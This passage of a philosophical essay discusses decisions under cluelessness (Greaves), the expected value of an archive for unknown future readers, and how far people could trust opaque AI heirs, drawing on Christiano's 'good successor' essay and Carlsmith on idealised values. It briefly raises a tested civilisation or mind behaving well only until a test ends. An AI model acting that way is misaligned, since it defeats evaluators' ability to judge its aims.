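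Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) by separating two kinds of case. If you help an old man across the road, you hold up a driver, who gets home a minute later, and different children may be born as a result. One of their descendants may be a tyrant, but you have no more reason to expect this than to expect that helping him will prevent a tyrant. The two possibilities cancel out in your expectations, so the old man's safety decides whether you should help. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness. Lenman had considered this reply and did not trust the principle that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we know no reason to favour one. The principle does lead to contradictions when applied carelessly, because there is often more than one way to divide up the possibilities. Greaves thinks some version of it must be legitimate in cases this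 symmetrical.

In *complex* cluelessness, we have some reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the other to, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a gift to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, which may make the population larger or, if parents then choose to have fewer children, smaller. Either change might be good or bad for the economy, the climate and political stability, and there are serious arguments on each side. Because these arguments are not symmetrical, we have no grounds for assuming that they cancel out.

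One way to tell the two apart is to add a small bonus. If you have no reason to prefer the left-hand pavement to the right, a five-pound note lying on the left settles it. If you cannot decide whether a larger population would be better for the world over the next thousand years, an extra five pounds for the charity will not help you much in deciding.

Few people know so little about their heirs that their cluelessness might seem to be the simple kind. Most know that machine heirs would have learned from human writing, which may be a reason for hope, and that competition may have selected the machines for something other than kindness. Their situation is closer to Greaves's charity example than to the example of the old man at the kerb.

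### An archive for unknown readers

Suppose someone can build an archive of human knowledge for readers she knows nothing about. Suppose also, using invented figures, that building it uses up 1 unit of value and that the outcome is worth +100 if the readers put it to good use, −100 if they put it to bad use, and 0 if they ignore it.

| Chance of good use | Chance of bad use | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
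| 2% | 2% | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 2 − 0.5 − 1 = +0.5 |
| 2% | Anywhere from 0.5% to 2% | Anywhere from +0.5 to −1 |

If good and bad use are equally likely, their expected effects cancel out and she has wasted the cost of building the archive. If bad use is only a quarter as likely as good use, the archive is worth building, although its readers will most probably ignore it. In general, if *g* is the chance of good use and *b* the chance of bad use, the expected result is 100 × (*g* − *b*) − 1, so she should build it if *g* is more than one percentage point higher than *b*.

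The formula gives the same result whether the readers use the archive to cure a disease, compose an opera, or do something good that she has no word for. She needs evidence that good use is sufficiently more likely than bad, and she can get it without learning anything about her readers. If most of the danger lies in a few recipes for nerve gas, for example, leaving them out might reduce *b* from 2% to 0.5%. A forester on Visingsö was in a similar position if he thought that people of any period were more likely to benefit from a wood than to be harmed by it.

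She also needs some idea of how bad the bad uses could be. If the worst is −400 rather than −100, a 0.5% chance of it is enough to bring the expected result back to 2 − 2 − 1 = −1.

The bottom row is a small case of complex cluelessness. Her evidence does not favour any figure between 0.5% and 2%, and the archive is worth building only at one end of that range. She could calculate with the midpoint, but she would have no reason to choose it. More evidence about the direction would help her, even if she understood the readers no better.

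### When the judge is an opaque mind

These sums only work if someone can sort uses into good and bad. The builder can do this herself as long as the effects fall on beings she knows something about. She can call it good if opaque readers use her chemistry to stop animals from suffering and bad if they use it to poison people, whatever the readers think they are doing. Humans living under opaque minds could give her much evidence of this kind. But an archive might also be good or bad for the opaque minds themselves in ways she could not recognise, and then only they could tell her which it was.

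The readers' word is evidence of good aims only if readers with good aims would tend to report something different from readers with bad ones. Suppose she thinks good and bad aims are equally likely. If both kinds of reader would have a 95% chance of reporting that they had put the archive to excellent use, the report doesn't change the odds. If readers with bad aims would have only a 19% chance of reporting this, the same report makes good aims five times as likely as bad ones. She can seldom know these figures, but readers whose aims were bad by her standards might still be pleased with their work, and might honestly say so.

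A record of past judgements would help more. If a mind had advised people on a thousand questions they were later able to settle, and had nearly always been right, they would have some reason to trust it on a question they could not settle. Patients come to trust a doctor in this way. Plenty Coups reasoned similarly when he concluded from the government's conduct that nobody could ever wholly trust it. But the questions people can check may differ from those they cannot. A mind might be reliable about bridges and medicines because people would notice its mistakes, and they could infer little from that about what it would do with a galaxy.

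That leaves how the mind got its aims. People often trust a result because they trust the process behind it, as when they accept a jury's verdict without hearing the evidence.

### Upbringing and the good successor

Parents do not know what their children will value at fifty, and they often disapprove when they find out. Yet few regard the next generation as strangers whom it is risky to trust. Parents have had years to correct their children and hear their objections. Children also inherit human needs and feelings that parents did not have to teach. It is uncertain how much of parents' trust depends on the upbringing and how much on the inheritance.

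In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers how far such trust extends to machines. An *unaligned* AI here is one whose preferences differ from ours. He distinguishes two reasons why a universe full of successful AI systems might be good. The systems might want what we want, or they might want something else but flourish on their own terms, so that we could be happy for them. He calls an AI a *good successor* if it would be reasonable to build it and hand it control of the universe.

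Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs might be good successors, but he rejects the idea that any sophisticated machine would be. He suggests that people who believe this are thinking of AIs as children we have raised, when they could as accurately think of them as corporations we have created. The pleasant image of our mechanical children spreading through space and making strange art is no more realistic than one of an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. A company also comes from people, learns from them and employs them, without coming to care about what they care about.

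In a more speculative part of the essay, he appeals to the golden rule. We might want a civilisation that held power over beings like us to be generous to them. Perhaps, then, we have reason to be generous to a civilisation that would have treated us well if our positions had been reversed. Something like this could serve as a test, because people might find out whether a simulated civilisation was generous without understanding its art or religion. The result would be the kind of evidence of direction that the archive builder needs. But a civilisation that suspected it was being tested would have a motive to behave generously until the test was over.

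### Carlsmith on reflection

People might also trust idealised reflection. Those who do suppose that their present values are partly mistaken, and that if they knew more and had longer to think, they would come closer to the truth, or at least to what they really care about. Our heirs might hold the values we would have reached this way. Their aims could then look bizarre to us for the same reason that a person's considered views would have looked bizarre to her at six.

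In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a problem with appealing to a person's idealised values. There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values, with nothing to show that one of them is right. Someone could spend a thousand years reading alone or arguing with friends, and might meet the same arguments in a different order. Some of the resulting changes would be improvements and others would be corruption, and people have to tell them apart using their present, unimproved judgement. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", an enormously expanded version of himself, and asks why he should defer to what this being wants. If galaxy Joe cared about something that did not matter to the actual Joe, calling him "idealised" would give the actual Joe little reason to defer.

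Carlsmith raises a further doubt in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky fears that a powerful AI whose values differed even slightly from ours would create a world we would find worthless, because small differences become large ones when a mind pursues its aims to the extreme. Carlsmith points out that this argument also applies to humans. Two neighbours who agree about nearly everything might want very different universes after unlimited reflection and with unlimited power. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, people should not trust their neighbours with it either, or their own later selves.

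Carlsmith does not take the argument as a reason to relax about machines, though some readers will infer that there is nothing special to fear from AI. That would be an odd conclusion, because a neighbour shares our dislike of pain and loneliness through having the same kind of body and growing up with the same need for other people, and a machine may share neither. Other readers will infer that nobody should ever have so much power. The argument suggests that trust in heirs should be a matter of degree and depend on how much any one of them can do, since a mind with slightly wrong values is less dangerous if it has to bargain with others.

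Trust in a process also weakens with distance. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing on whatever made the previous generation's aims good, and nothing lost ever comes back. The chance that it survives twenty generations is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the chance that it survives fifty is about 8%. If later generations can repair their predecessors' mistakes, as the Crow did when they found new uses for an old word, the chance falls more slowly. Either way, someone who builds an archive for the earliest heirs, whose teachers she may have met, has better grounds for her work than someone who builds one for the fiftieth generation.
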